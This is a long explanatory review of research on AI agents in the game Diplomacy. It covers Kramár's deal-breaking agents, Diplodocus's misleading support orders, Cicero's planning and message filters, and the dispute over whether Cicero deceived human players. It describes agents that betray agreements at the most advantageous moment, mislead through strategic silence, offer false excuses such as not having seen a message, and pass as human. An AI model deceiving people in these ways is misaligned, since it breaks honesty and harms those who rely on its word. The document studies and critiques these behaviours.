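This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory to how two parties should share the gains from a deal. The score is the product of the two parties' gains, so a deal that adds 6 percentage points to A's chances and 1 to B's scores 6, while one that adds 3 to each scores 9. Each agent then chose one of the proposals that involved it, and a deal took effect if both partners chose it.

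Agents that could make binding deals beat agents that could not negotiate. They won up to 56% more often when the deals were peace agreements, and up to about 2.5 times as often when the deals covered complete sets of orders.

The researchers then let some agents break their deals. These deviators negotiated exactly as the honest agents did. Simple deviators then chose their moves as though they had agreed to nothing. Conditional deviators assumed that their partners would keep the deal, looked for the best reply, and broke their own side whenever that seemed to give them any advantage. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents.

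This experiment avoids a difficulty that Wongkamjan and colleagues faced with human players, whose beliefs nobody had recorded. Here, an honest agent's expectations are known because it planned by simulating only the moves that the deal allowed its partner to make. When the partner was a deviator, those expectations were often wrong, and the deviator benefited. However, the researchers wrote the rules for breaking agreements, and the deviators did not learn them in training. The results therefore show when betrayal helps a player in Diplomacy, but not whether a program would start betraying its partners unprompted.

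### Punishing the agents that broke their word

In one of two defences that Kramár and colleagues tried, an agent refused all further deals with any partner that had broken an agreement with it. This removed much of the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups all of it.

The other kind, the sanctioning agents, retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximized their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 25%, and another would leave them with 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent would choose the first, but a sanctioning agent would choose the second because it lowers the deviator's chance by 10 percentage points and its own by only 2. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

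The researchers also built a deviator that waited, keeping every agreement until the gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to do much about it. They tuned both thresholds over many thousands of games against six sanctioning agents. In the peace version, the best deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements and broke one at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. In the version where deals covered complete sets of orders, it kept 99.7%. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents in the peace version and 1.0% more often in the other. In a seven-player game, 1.7% is roughly the difference between winning 14.5% of games and winning 14.3%.

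In the few games where the agent broke an agreement, it won about 53% of the time. The betrayals may not have caused those wins, because the agent broke agreements only when circumstances already favoured it.

Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as almost entirely truthful. That is correct by a count of broken commitments, but the count gives every agreement equal weight. This agent was built to break its word when doing so would help it most, so a partner who relied on its record of 99.8% would be badly prepared for that turn. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game, and the researchers suggest that the rules of Diplomacy may simply reward this.

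Imposing sanctions also hurts the agents that impose them. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable, because an agent could do better by letting others punish the deviators or by breaking a few agreements itself. Agents also started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might reward honesty more.

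### Diplodocus and the useless support order

In October 2022, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues presented Diplodocus in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplodocus had no way to make a promise, because players in no-press Diplomacy can communicate only through their orders.

To learn how people signal through orders, which self-play alone would not teach it, Diplodocus started from a network that imitated human moves in about 46,000 online games. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for unusual play. Each player in its calculations was assumed to maximise

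expected score − λ × (distance from human-like play).

The distance is zero when a player chooses moves with the same probabilities as the imitation network, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. Lowering λ therefore shifts play from human-like toward aiming almost entirely at winning. Diplodocus planned as though all players, including itself, had a range of λ values, but then chose its own moves using the lowest. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the program works this way because other players do not know what kind of player it is. The design thus relied on others expecting more conventional play than they would get.

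The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was present but not which player it was. The two versions scored 27% and 26% on average, compared with an equal share of about 14%, and came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. A program trained by self-play without human data scored 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

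Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, described to Dharna and colleagues a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home supply centres, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which threatened Austria less than armies would have because fleets cannot move inland. It also repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian units in holding their positions, although this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read these orders as an offer to work together. He began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

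Experienced players recognise a meaning in a support order that has no military use, so such an order can give them a false belief about what comes next. Unlike an equilibrium bluff in poker, Diplodocus's support orders helped it only if Zijlstra believed them. They were not lies, because a support order asserts nothing, and Diplodocus had made no promise that it could break. Any measure of deception that compares messages with moves would miss deception through orders like these.

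It is much less clear whether Diplodocus supported Austria in order to attack it later. The program looked only one turn ahead and stored no plan from one turn to the next. It may have given friendly orders because people in that position often do, and then attacked because Austria had become an easy target. Three experts reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which, and one noticed that a version of Diplodocus seemed to reassess its alliances every turn and so wasted some of its good signalling. To a neighbouring player, that would look like treachery.

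Another possible explanation is that the program favoured useless support orders because of their effect on the neighbour, even without planning the attack itself. The network that estimated the value of a position received earlier orders as part of its input. In training, it could have learned that a neighbour who has just received support is less likely to attack or to guard the border.

One remembered game is not enough to show which explanation is right or how often this happened. Players remember a betrayal better than an alliance that went as expected. Another expert praised the other version of Diplodocus for leaving weak allies alone when its units were well placed to attack them, but an expert found a different program in the tournament "a little duplicitous" because it signalled friendship to everyone while remaining ready to attack. A fair test would compare how often Diplodocus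 attacked neighbours it had given useless support with how often it attacked neighbours it had not supported, and make the same comparison for human players.

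## How Cicero planned and talked, 2022

Cicero combined a planner much like Diplodocus's with a language model, so it could make promises to other players as well as choose moves. Meta presented it in November 2022 as the first program to play full-press Diplomacy at a human level. To keep it mostly honest, its developers had it base each message on the moves it was planning at the time.

### One turn, from message to orders

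Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays France and is at war with England. Cicero has offered to call off the fight, and England replies that it will leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then goes through these steps:

1. A model that imitates human players predicts everyone's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
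2. A planning algorithm shifts these predictions towards orders that would benefit the players giving them. It then picks the orders for France that do best against the result.
3. Cicero combines its own planned orders with a set of orders that it would like England to give. The developers call this combination an intent.
4. A language model writes possible replies that fit the intent.
5. Filters reject replies that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away, and Cicero sends one of the others.

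Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it submits the last orders it planned. In one example, it predicted an 85% chance that England would leave the Channel, so it pulled back its fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. When the developers replaced England's reply with an angry refusal, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, kept its armies on the coast and sent the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

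### Learning to write messages

The developers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included conversation, about 12.9 million messages in all. They took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict the messages in these games. The model received as input the sender's earlier conversations, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, the developers set the skill to 5 so that the model would write like roughly the best fifth of players.

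A model trained only in this way would write typical Diplomacy messages regardless of what Cicero was planning. The developers therefore added an intent to the input for each message. If Cicero is playing England and the intent includes moving an army to Belgium, the model might generate a message asking Germany to support the landing. If the intent includes moving the army to Norway instead, the model might generate a message asking whether Russia minds.

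Human players had left no record of what they were planning when they wrote their messages. The orders they gave later are a poor substitute, because a player may have been lying or may have changed plans. In the earlier example, France writes that its army in Paris is going to Picardy and then moves it to Burgundy. If the developers had labelled that message with the move to Burgundy, the model would have learned to lie, mentioning Picardy when Cicero was planning to take Burgundy.

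To avoid this, the developers trained a second model to work out orders from what players wrote. To choose its training data, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they scored each turn by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next one, and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The second model then labelled every message in the collection, lies included, with the orders it suggested. To make the model take each message at face value, the developers cut off the conversation at that message and added the line "I've entered those orders" from each side. France's lie would therefore get the label Picardy.

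On 194 messages that the developers labelled by hand, the second model's orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Dropping the suspect turns added only the last four points of that gain. The score could miss a lie that nobody was likely to complain about, so some deceptive turns probably stayed in the training data.

Two expert players on the team then compared three versions of the language model in 126 situations they had picked as interesting. They rated the messages before any filtering, without knowing which version had written each one.

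| What the model received | Message fits the board | Message fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

### Predicting moves from promises and interests

Other players can exploit an agent that plans by imitating people. In one test position Cicero played England, and its imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not done, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as a sign of one.

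Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by balancing imitation against self-interest. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it for games without conversation. Diplodocus used a later version of it, with the same formula for what each player tries to maximise:

U = u − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses each possible order, u is the score the player can expect from them, and τ is the set of probabilities that the imitation model predicts. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from τ:

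D_KL(π ‖ τ) = the sum, over all orders a, of π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

As with Diplodocus, λ sets the weight given to human habits.

The program finds π by repetition. In each round it calculates Q(a), the score that order a would earn on average against its current predictions for the other players. It then sets

new probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

scales the results so that they add up to 1, and averages them with the results of earlier rounds. The scores come from a network that learned through self-play to predict each player's final score from the board. The researchers behind *Should I Trust You?* later reused this network to look for deceptive proposals.

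Suppose England has promised to leave the Channel but could attack the French port of Brest instead. Given the promise, the imitation model predicts a 90% chance that England leaves. England can expect 15% of the points if it leaves and 20% if it attacks. With λ = 0.3, leaving gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(0.15/0.3) = 1.48, and attacking gets 0.1 × exp(0.20/0.3) = 0.19. The predicted chance of leaving is 1.48 / 1.67, about 88%. With λ = 0.0098, the same calculation gives 5%.

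Like Diplodocus, Cicero used a range of λ values, drawing one at random each round from six between 0.001 and 0.3. The table shows, for each λ value, the predicted chance that England leaves. In the middle column, England has made no promise, and the imitation model gives it only a 30% chance of leaving. In the last column, England has made the promise, but the two scores are swapped, so leaving scores higher.

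| λ | Promise, attacking earns more | No promise, attacking earns more | Promise, leaving earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 27% | 91% |
| 0.096 | 84% | 20% | 94% |
| 0.031 | 64% | 8% | 98% |
| 0.0098 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.0031 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 9% | 97% |

When λ is large, the prediction stays close to the imitation model's. When it is small, England simply takes the order that earns more, and the promise makes no difference. On average the promise raises the chance of leaving from 9% to 40% even though England would gain by breaking it. (The real program also updated the scores as its predictions for other players changed, and it used larger values of λ in positions where the outcome was hard to predict.)

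Cicero's only defence against liars was its planner. A promise changed the imitation model's prediction of what the promiser would do, and the planner then adjusted that prediction according to what the promiser stood to gain. Cicero never classified messages as honest or deceptive. The planner also protected Cicero from bad offers. In a third version of the Channel example, England agreed to leave only if Cicero moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

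Jacob and colleagues had measured the effect of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, their program predicted human orders about as accurately as a pure imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than planners that ignored human habits, and predicted human orders better than those planners did. Taking some account of human habits therefore made the program stronger as well as easier to play with.

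### Choosing orders and what to ask for

Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so Cicero ran the planner separately for each opponent, using only what the two of them had written to each other. If it had agreed with Austria to attack Turkey, for example, its prediction for Turkey should not assume that Turkey knew. It then combined the six predictions and chose for itself the set of orders a with the highest value of

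u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a).

The second term favours orders that a person would probably give after Cicero's conversations, which are usually the orders Cicero has agreed to. But the term is small. A set of orders ten times less likely than another loses 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score. Cicero would therefore abandon an agreed move for one that looked ten times less likely if the switch gained more than that. For comparison, the average score in a seven-player game is 14.3%.

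The intent also included orders for the recipient. Cicero considered orders that the recipient was reasonably likely to give, according to both the planner and a model of what people usually talk about. It then chose the ones that were best for itself, so it tended to ask for favours that the other player might grant.

### The filters

The language model made mistakes, so Bakhtin and colleagues added filters. One was a group of 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from faulty ones, such as a message with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". In a test on 362 expert-labelled messages, the group caught 83% of the nonsensical ones. It was also strict, rejecting 53% of the messages it checked in the league games.

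Another filter compared each message with Cicero's plan. A model estimated how likely Cicero's planned orders were before and after the message, and Cicero discarded the message if the estimate fell noticeably. The filter should discard a promise to stay out of Burgundy, for example, if Cicero is about to move there. It discarded 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan and 24% of the rest.

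The 65% is a rough figure. According to Brown and colleagues, only 20 of the 1,013 messages in the test contradicted the plan, so the filter caught 13 of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The developers had also tuned the filter on the same messages. If these figures are right, about 0.9% of the messages that passed still contradicted the plan, which would be roughly one per game, since Cicero sent about 130 messages per game. But the test used an early version of the program, and the final one may have done better or worse.

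The last main filter was meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, since a neighbour who hears about an attack can defend against it. Cicero took eight possible messages, predicted how the recipient would move after reading each one, and calculated how well its own planned orders would then do. If the results for the best and worst messages differed enough, it dropped the three worst messages and picked one of the others at random. The developers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

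Together, the last two filters made Cicero more likely to keep quiet about its attacks. The check against the plan would probably reject a message that denied an attack, and the check for leaks would probably reject one that announced it, but a friendly message about something else could pass both.

### What the honesty design covered

The language model always received the orders that Cicero was actually planning for the current turn. Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero, confirmed this in December 2022, when the developers answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. He added that Cicero might withhold details from a player it was planning to attack.

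Cicero planned orders only for the current turn, so it had no plan behind its promises about later turns. A model that imitated people filled in the rest of its intent, which extended to the next turn in which units move. Meta published an exchange from 1901, the first year of a game, in which Italy tells Cicero, playing Austria, that it will need help against Turkey in 1902. Cicero replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" It had not worked out whether helping Italy then would be a good idea. The reply reflects what a person might have promised at that point.

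An intent also contained orders for only two players. It did not include a third player's plans, what that player had told Cicero, or the reasons for a move. When Cicero wrote about any of these, the language model generated the content, and only the general filters could catch fabrications.

The design also did not hold Cicero to what it had written. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message, so a statement that was true in the first minute of a turn could be false by the fourth, and it had no step for telling the recipient about the change. To keep up with fast games, the developers also gave each conversation its own computer, which started planning again only when that player wrote. A message to France could therefore rely on a plan that Cicero had already dropped after a newer message from Germany. The models could take in only the last few turns of conversation, so older promises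 eventually dropped out of their input.

The design therefore worked against lies about the current turn, but it did little to prevent broken commitments, and the filter for leaks encouraged omission. But Cicero's training never rewarded it for deceiving anyone. Unlike Facebook's 2017 bargaining programs, which had learned which words earned them points, Cicero played against itself without messages, and its language model learned only to imitate people. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that the agent learned on its own to balance deception and honesty, but nothing in the training its developers describe would have taught it this.

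### Forty games against people who did not know

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. Unless someone won outright, each player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players.

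Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the six opponents in each game shared whatever it did not win. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. The player ahead of it averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won the league's 21-participant tournament. These results show that Cicero was a strong player, but they don't show that it could beat the best, because the league included newcomers as well as experienced tournament players.

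Cicero's developers did not tell its opponents that one of the players was an AI. The website had a general notice about AI research, and after the experiment the developers told everyone and asked permission to publish their conversations. They said they had kept it secret because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known AI differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. One league player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody raised the suspicion during play. The short turns probably helped Cicero avoid detection, because people had little time to question odd messages and made similar mistakes themselves. The developers had originally planned 24-hour turns, but those games took too long to finish.

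The league result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from talking. The developers never tested a silent version against people, because they expected players to find it frustrating and quickly recognise it as an AI. Jonathan Gratch, a negotiation researcher quoted by USC ICT, questioned how much the talking contributed, and pointed out that experts had rated about 10% of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plan or the board. That figure comes from the test of unfiltered messages, so opponents probably saw fewer such errors.

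The other evidence on whether communication helped Cicero is mixed. Wongkamjan and colleagues removed some of Cicero's ability to communicate and found that it won just as well. In the developers' own simulations, a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six complete copies of Cicero, below an equal share of 14.3%. The developers also compared the orders Cicero gave in league games with the ones it would have given before any conversation that turn. Conversation raised the number of supported moves it successfully coordinated with other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

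## Did Cicero deceive? The dispute from 2022 to 2026

Cicero's developers and its critics agree that it sometimes promised one thing and did another. The developers say it changed its plans, while Park and colleagues say it lied and, in one game, plotted a betrayal in advance. Settling the dispute would require knowing what Cicero was planning when it wrote each message, which transcripts of the games don't show.

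### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but admitted that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta was less guarded in its publicity, offering a video on its Cicero web page in which two of the developers discuss honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player.

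Mike Lewis, one of the developers, made the best-known claim. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because all its messages corresponded to actions it was planning at the time. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay that criticises both sides, he added that Cicero sometimes changed its mind.

The developers said much the same on Reddit in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official. They wrote that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. The team could see its plans, and he said these showed that it meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later.

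All these statements are about whether Cicero meant a message when it sent it, not whether it would keep its word afterwards. Park and colleagues report Lewis as claiming that Cicero would never intentionally backstab "by attacking its allies", but the quoted words are their addition. Some of their examples refute this stronger claim but not the one Lewis made.

### The case against Cicero

In 2023 Park and colleagues went through transcripts of Cicero's games. They hold that an honest commitment has to be sincere when a player makes it, and that the player then has to keep it. They argue that Cicero failed on both counts, and give these examples:

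- **The North Sea.** Playing France, Cicero discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany. It then told England that it would help to defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- **The demilitarised zone.** In the same game, Cicero agreed with England that both would keep their units out of an area between them. Soon afterwards it suggested to Germany that they attack England.
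- **The attack on Russia.** Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria.
- **The girlfriend.** Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes during a game. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

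Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero was "an expert liar". Two of them, Park and Goldstein, called it "a master of deception" in *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article in The Conversation.

A Meta spokesperson later told the press that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the research. The statement did not address any of the examples. The developers' most detailed defence is still the one they wrote on Reddit eight months before the survey appeared.

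### Testing the examples against the design

Since the transcripts don't include Cicero's plans, any explanation of these examples is an inference from how the program worked.

The North Sea is the hardest case. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. The order of events is weaker evidence than it would be for a person, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. It might have planned to attack while writing to Germany, to support England while writing to England, and to attack again a minute later. Its message to England could also have relied on an outdated plan, because Cicero ran each conversation on a separate computer. *We need to talk about Cicero* also reads the opening exchange as a question about which of the two players should move to the North Sea,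 so Cicero may not yet have decided to betray England.

Cicero may also have made the promise without a plan that covered it. It told England what it would do if someone invaded, which may have referred to a later turn, for which it planned no orders. Or the message may have contradicted Cicero's plan, and the filter may have missed it.

None of these explanations requires Cicero to have planned a fake alliance, which is what Park and colleagues allege. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over time. It therefore could not have planned an alliance in order to betray it later. Within a single turn, though, the filter against leaks compared messages by how the recipient would probably move. If a reassuring message made England less likely to defend itself, the filter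 could have favoured it for that reason.

Cicero's last message to Germany is stronger evidence of deception than the promise. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes the words "England thinks I'm supporting him" from this message. The language model could read all of Cicero's conversations, so it could have written this by comparing them, even if the planner had never intended a betrayal. But Cicero then attacked England without correcting the mistaken belief it had described. If deception includes leaving a useful false belief uncorrected, Cicero deceived England at that point, even if the earlier promise was sincere.

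The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia look more like ordinary broken commitments. Both agreements were meant to last, but Cicero had a plan for only one turn of them. It may have been sincere about that turn and then found a better move on a later one. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a reader who goes further, suggesting that "I will keep Gal a DMZ" (a promise to stay out of Galicia, on the border between Austria and Russia) may not be a commitment at all, only what winning players tend to write in that position. This is a fair description of Cicero's promises about later turns, but it seems too strong for promises about the current turn, since the developers trained the language model to match its messages to planned orders.

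Cicero's explanation to Russia is poor evidence about its motives. The planner predicted Russia's moves, so it may have predicted an attack, but the language model received only the planned orders and not the reasons for them. Brown and colleagues observed that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complicated set of moves, and they trained a classifier to catch bad justifications. The reply is probably what a human player would have written after such an attack, whatever the planner had calculated.

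Cicero's message about a girlfriend imitated the way people talk. It mentioned no moves, so it could not be checked against Cicero's plan. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, which is plausible, but nothing indicates that Cicero wrote it for that purpose. The developers had trained Cicero to write as people do and had decided not to tell its opponents that it was a program. They were therefore more responsible than Cicero for the false belief that it was human, which the message supported.

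*We need to talk about Cicero* explains the whole pattern differently. It argues that Meta's rule against backstabbing was vague, and that Cicero exploited the vagueness because deception helps players win. But Cicero's reinforcement learning took place without any messages, so it couldn't learn from it which messages won games. Only the filter against leaks selected messages by their expected results, and it did so during play.

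### Silence, and the excuse that followed

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped to develop Cicero, described this selection to Dharna and colleagues in 2026. He says that Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing. When it had decided to attack a player, or do something else the player would dislike, it stopped writing to them. The language model produced messages that were honest about the plan, and a filter rejected all of them because sending them would have hurt Cicero. The same thing sometimes happened when an ally turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero, so the ally got no answer.

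A filter can mislead in this way even if every message is honest. Suppose Cicero is about to take Norway from Russia, and the language model drafts three messages. One announces the attack, one says Cicero can't promise to stay out of Norway, and one wishes Russia luck against Turkey. All three are sincere. The first two would lead Russia to defend Norway, so a filter that judges messages by their results will favour the third. If the language model drafts only messages like the first two, Cicero does best by sending nothing. Brown and colleagues openly described the filter's purpose as choosing messages that would "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

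Zijlstra's explanation doesn't quite match the published design. The developers report that the filter against leaks removed at most three of eight possible messages, so it could not have silenced Cicero by itself. The other filters may have rejected the rest. Cicero may also have imitated human silence, since a separate component decided when to write and to whom. According to *On the Diplomacy AI*, players who suddenly write much less or stop are usually about to attack. A program that copied human habits could easily have picked this up.

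Because of that habit, silence is also a risky way to deceive an experienced opponent, who may take it as a warning. Cicero often repaired the damage with its next message. Zijlstra says that when Cicero was still working with a player but had just made a move the player would dislike, it would quite often begin the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, which left Cicero much better off. The excuse worked less well the second time on the same player.

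This excuse is a stronger example of a false statement than anything about the North Sea. Cicero processed each message it received and recalculated its plan, so it made the unwelcome move despite having the player's message. Zijlstra assumes that Cicero was repeating what people in the training data wrote after a silence, which seems right. The language model had no record of why Cicero had been silent, and neither the check against the plan nor the one for leaks tested whether an excuse was true. The traditional definition of a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and it is doubtful that Cicero did. Cicero's excuse counts as a lie much more easily under the looser test, because the program as a whole had information that contradicted it.

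Zijlstra was recalling events from about four years earlier, and he gives no figures or transcripts. But he worked on Cicero and had no obvious reason to make it look worse. His account is hard to reconcile with Goff's statement that Cicero only "lied" by accident. Cicero may have produced the excuse accidentally, through imitation, but developers had built the filter to hold back messages that would hurt Cicero.

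### Counting broken promises

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its league games, so a handful of examples can't show how often it misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Across all the games, people held 69 places and Cicero held 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that a computer was playing.

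Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation. Before negotiating, people entered the moves they were planning. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each one they received as true or a lie. The software that counted broken commitments also identified attempts at persuasion, and counted one as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not been planning.

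Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the player positions, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The table shows how Cicero and the human players treated each other.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that worked | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% | 1,005 (14.4%) | – |
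| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% | – | – |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% | – | 273 (5.3%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) |

The last column differs from the figures that Wongkamjan and colleagues report (3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to humans) because they divided both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%. People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other, compared with six times in the published figures.

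Software for detecting broken commitments flagged Cicero for breaking them to people half as often, per message, as it flagged people for breaking them to each other. This supports Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, but the software made many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found that only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it had flagged were real, a precision of 0.51. It had found 20 of the 28 real ones, a recall of 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy had agreed to a retreat if it lost Serbia, and the software misclassified this as a promise to move to Serbia.

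If the software made mistakes equally often with Cicero's messages and humans' messages, the true gap between them would be wider than the table shows, because false alarms would account for more of Cicero's total. But the software may have made more mistakes with humans, because it sometimes invented moves when a player answered only "Sure" or "Yes, I agree", and people may write such replies more often than Cicero does. The published check does not separate Cicero's messages from those of humans.

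Counting per message also favours players who send more messages. Each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, and each person sent about 107. They broke nearly the same number of commitments per game, about 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and about 1.4 for each person. Neither measure gives the share of promises that a player broke, since many messages contain no promise. The researchers labelled 8,878 passages of human conversation to train their software, and about half had no content about moves.

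The count also leaves out most of what Cicero's critics object to. The software checked only promised moves and looked back only one message, so it could not detect a false offer of a lasting alliance, a strategic silence, a made-up excuse or a false claim to have a girlfriend. The later classifier in *Should I Trust You?* uses Cicero's own network for judging positions. It predicted human lies more accurately than a fine-tuned Llama 3, a general language model that labelled almost half of the data as deceptive.

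### Suspicion and persuasion

People suspected Cicero's messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected each other's, but their suspicions are weak evidence of whether Cicero lied. In a sample from four games, people marked 289 of the messages they received as lies, and experts agreed about only five. People were no better at judging each other. They caught five of the 45 lies that other humans admitted telling them, and would have caught about three by marking the same number of messages at random.

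Their suspicion may have come more from knowing that they faced a program. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said so of the AI players. Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that people could reliably identify Cicero by the end of a game, with an average F-score of 0.81. An F-score combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of the programs that the player found, and 1 is perfect. But calling every opponent a program would also have scored about 0.8, because about two thirds of a player's opponents were Cicero.

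Jonathan May, one of the researchers, judged Cicero's conversation more harshly than the paper did. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he calls it "garbage" and says that it repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and does not reflect what Cicero is doing. For messages about the current turn, that last claim conflicts with the low rate of broken commitments and with the developers' tests of how well messages matched Cicero's plan. It is more accurate for promises about later turns and for excuses, because Cicero had no plan for them to reflect.

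Cicero and humans both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded with people only about half as often as other humans did. The software was more reliable on persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. These results may still understate how persuasive Cicero was in its league, where opponents did not know they were playing a program. People who think they are talking to a program may ignore even good suggestions.

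Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and four could not. In some games the three sent normal messages, in others only messages about moves, and in others random messages from old games. The most effective kind of message gained them an average of 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Park and colleagues say repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Deception may have helped, since people can be misled in ways that copies of Cicero can't, but Cicero usually won because its moves were strong.

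### What the two sides still disagree about

One disagreement is factual, over whether Cicero was planning to support England when it promised to do so. Goff said that the team could see Cicero's plans, but he was not discussing this game, and Park and colleagues had only the transcript. Meta has since released the program, so researchers could replay the position many times and record the plan behind each message. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans in their games, but they used them to measure persuasion and did not report whether its messages were sincere.

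Much of the remaining dispute depends on what counts as deception. Lewis and Goff considered a message honest if it matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues also require the sender to keep the promise, which *We need to talk about Cicero* argues is too strict. In its example, someone sincerely agrees to share a flat, then gets a dream job in another town. Backing out is not deceptive if they tell their future flatmate right away, but saying nothing for weeks is. Cicero did badly by this standard because it had no procedure for telling people that its plans had changed, and its filters tended to reject warnings that would put it at a disadvantage.

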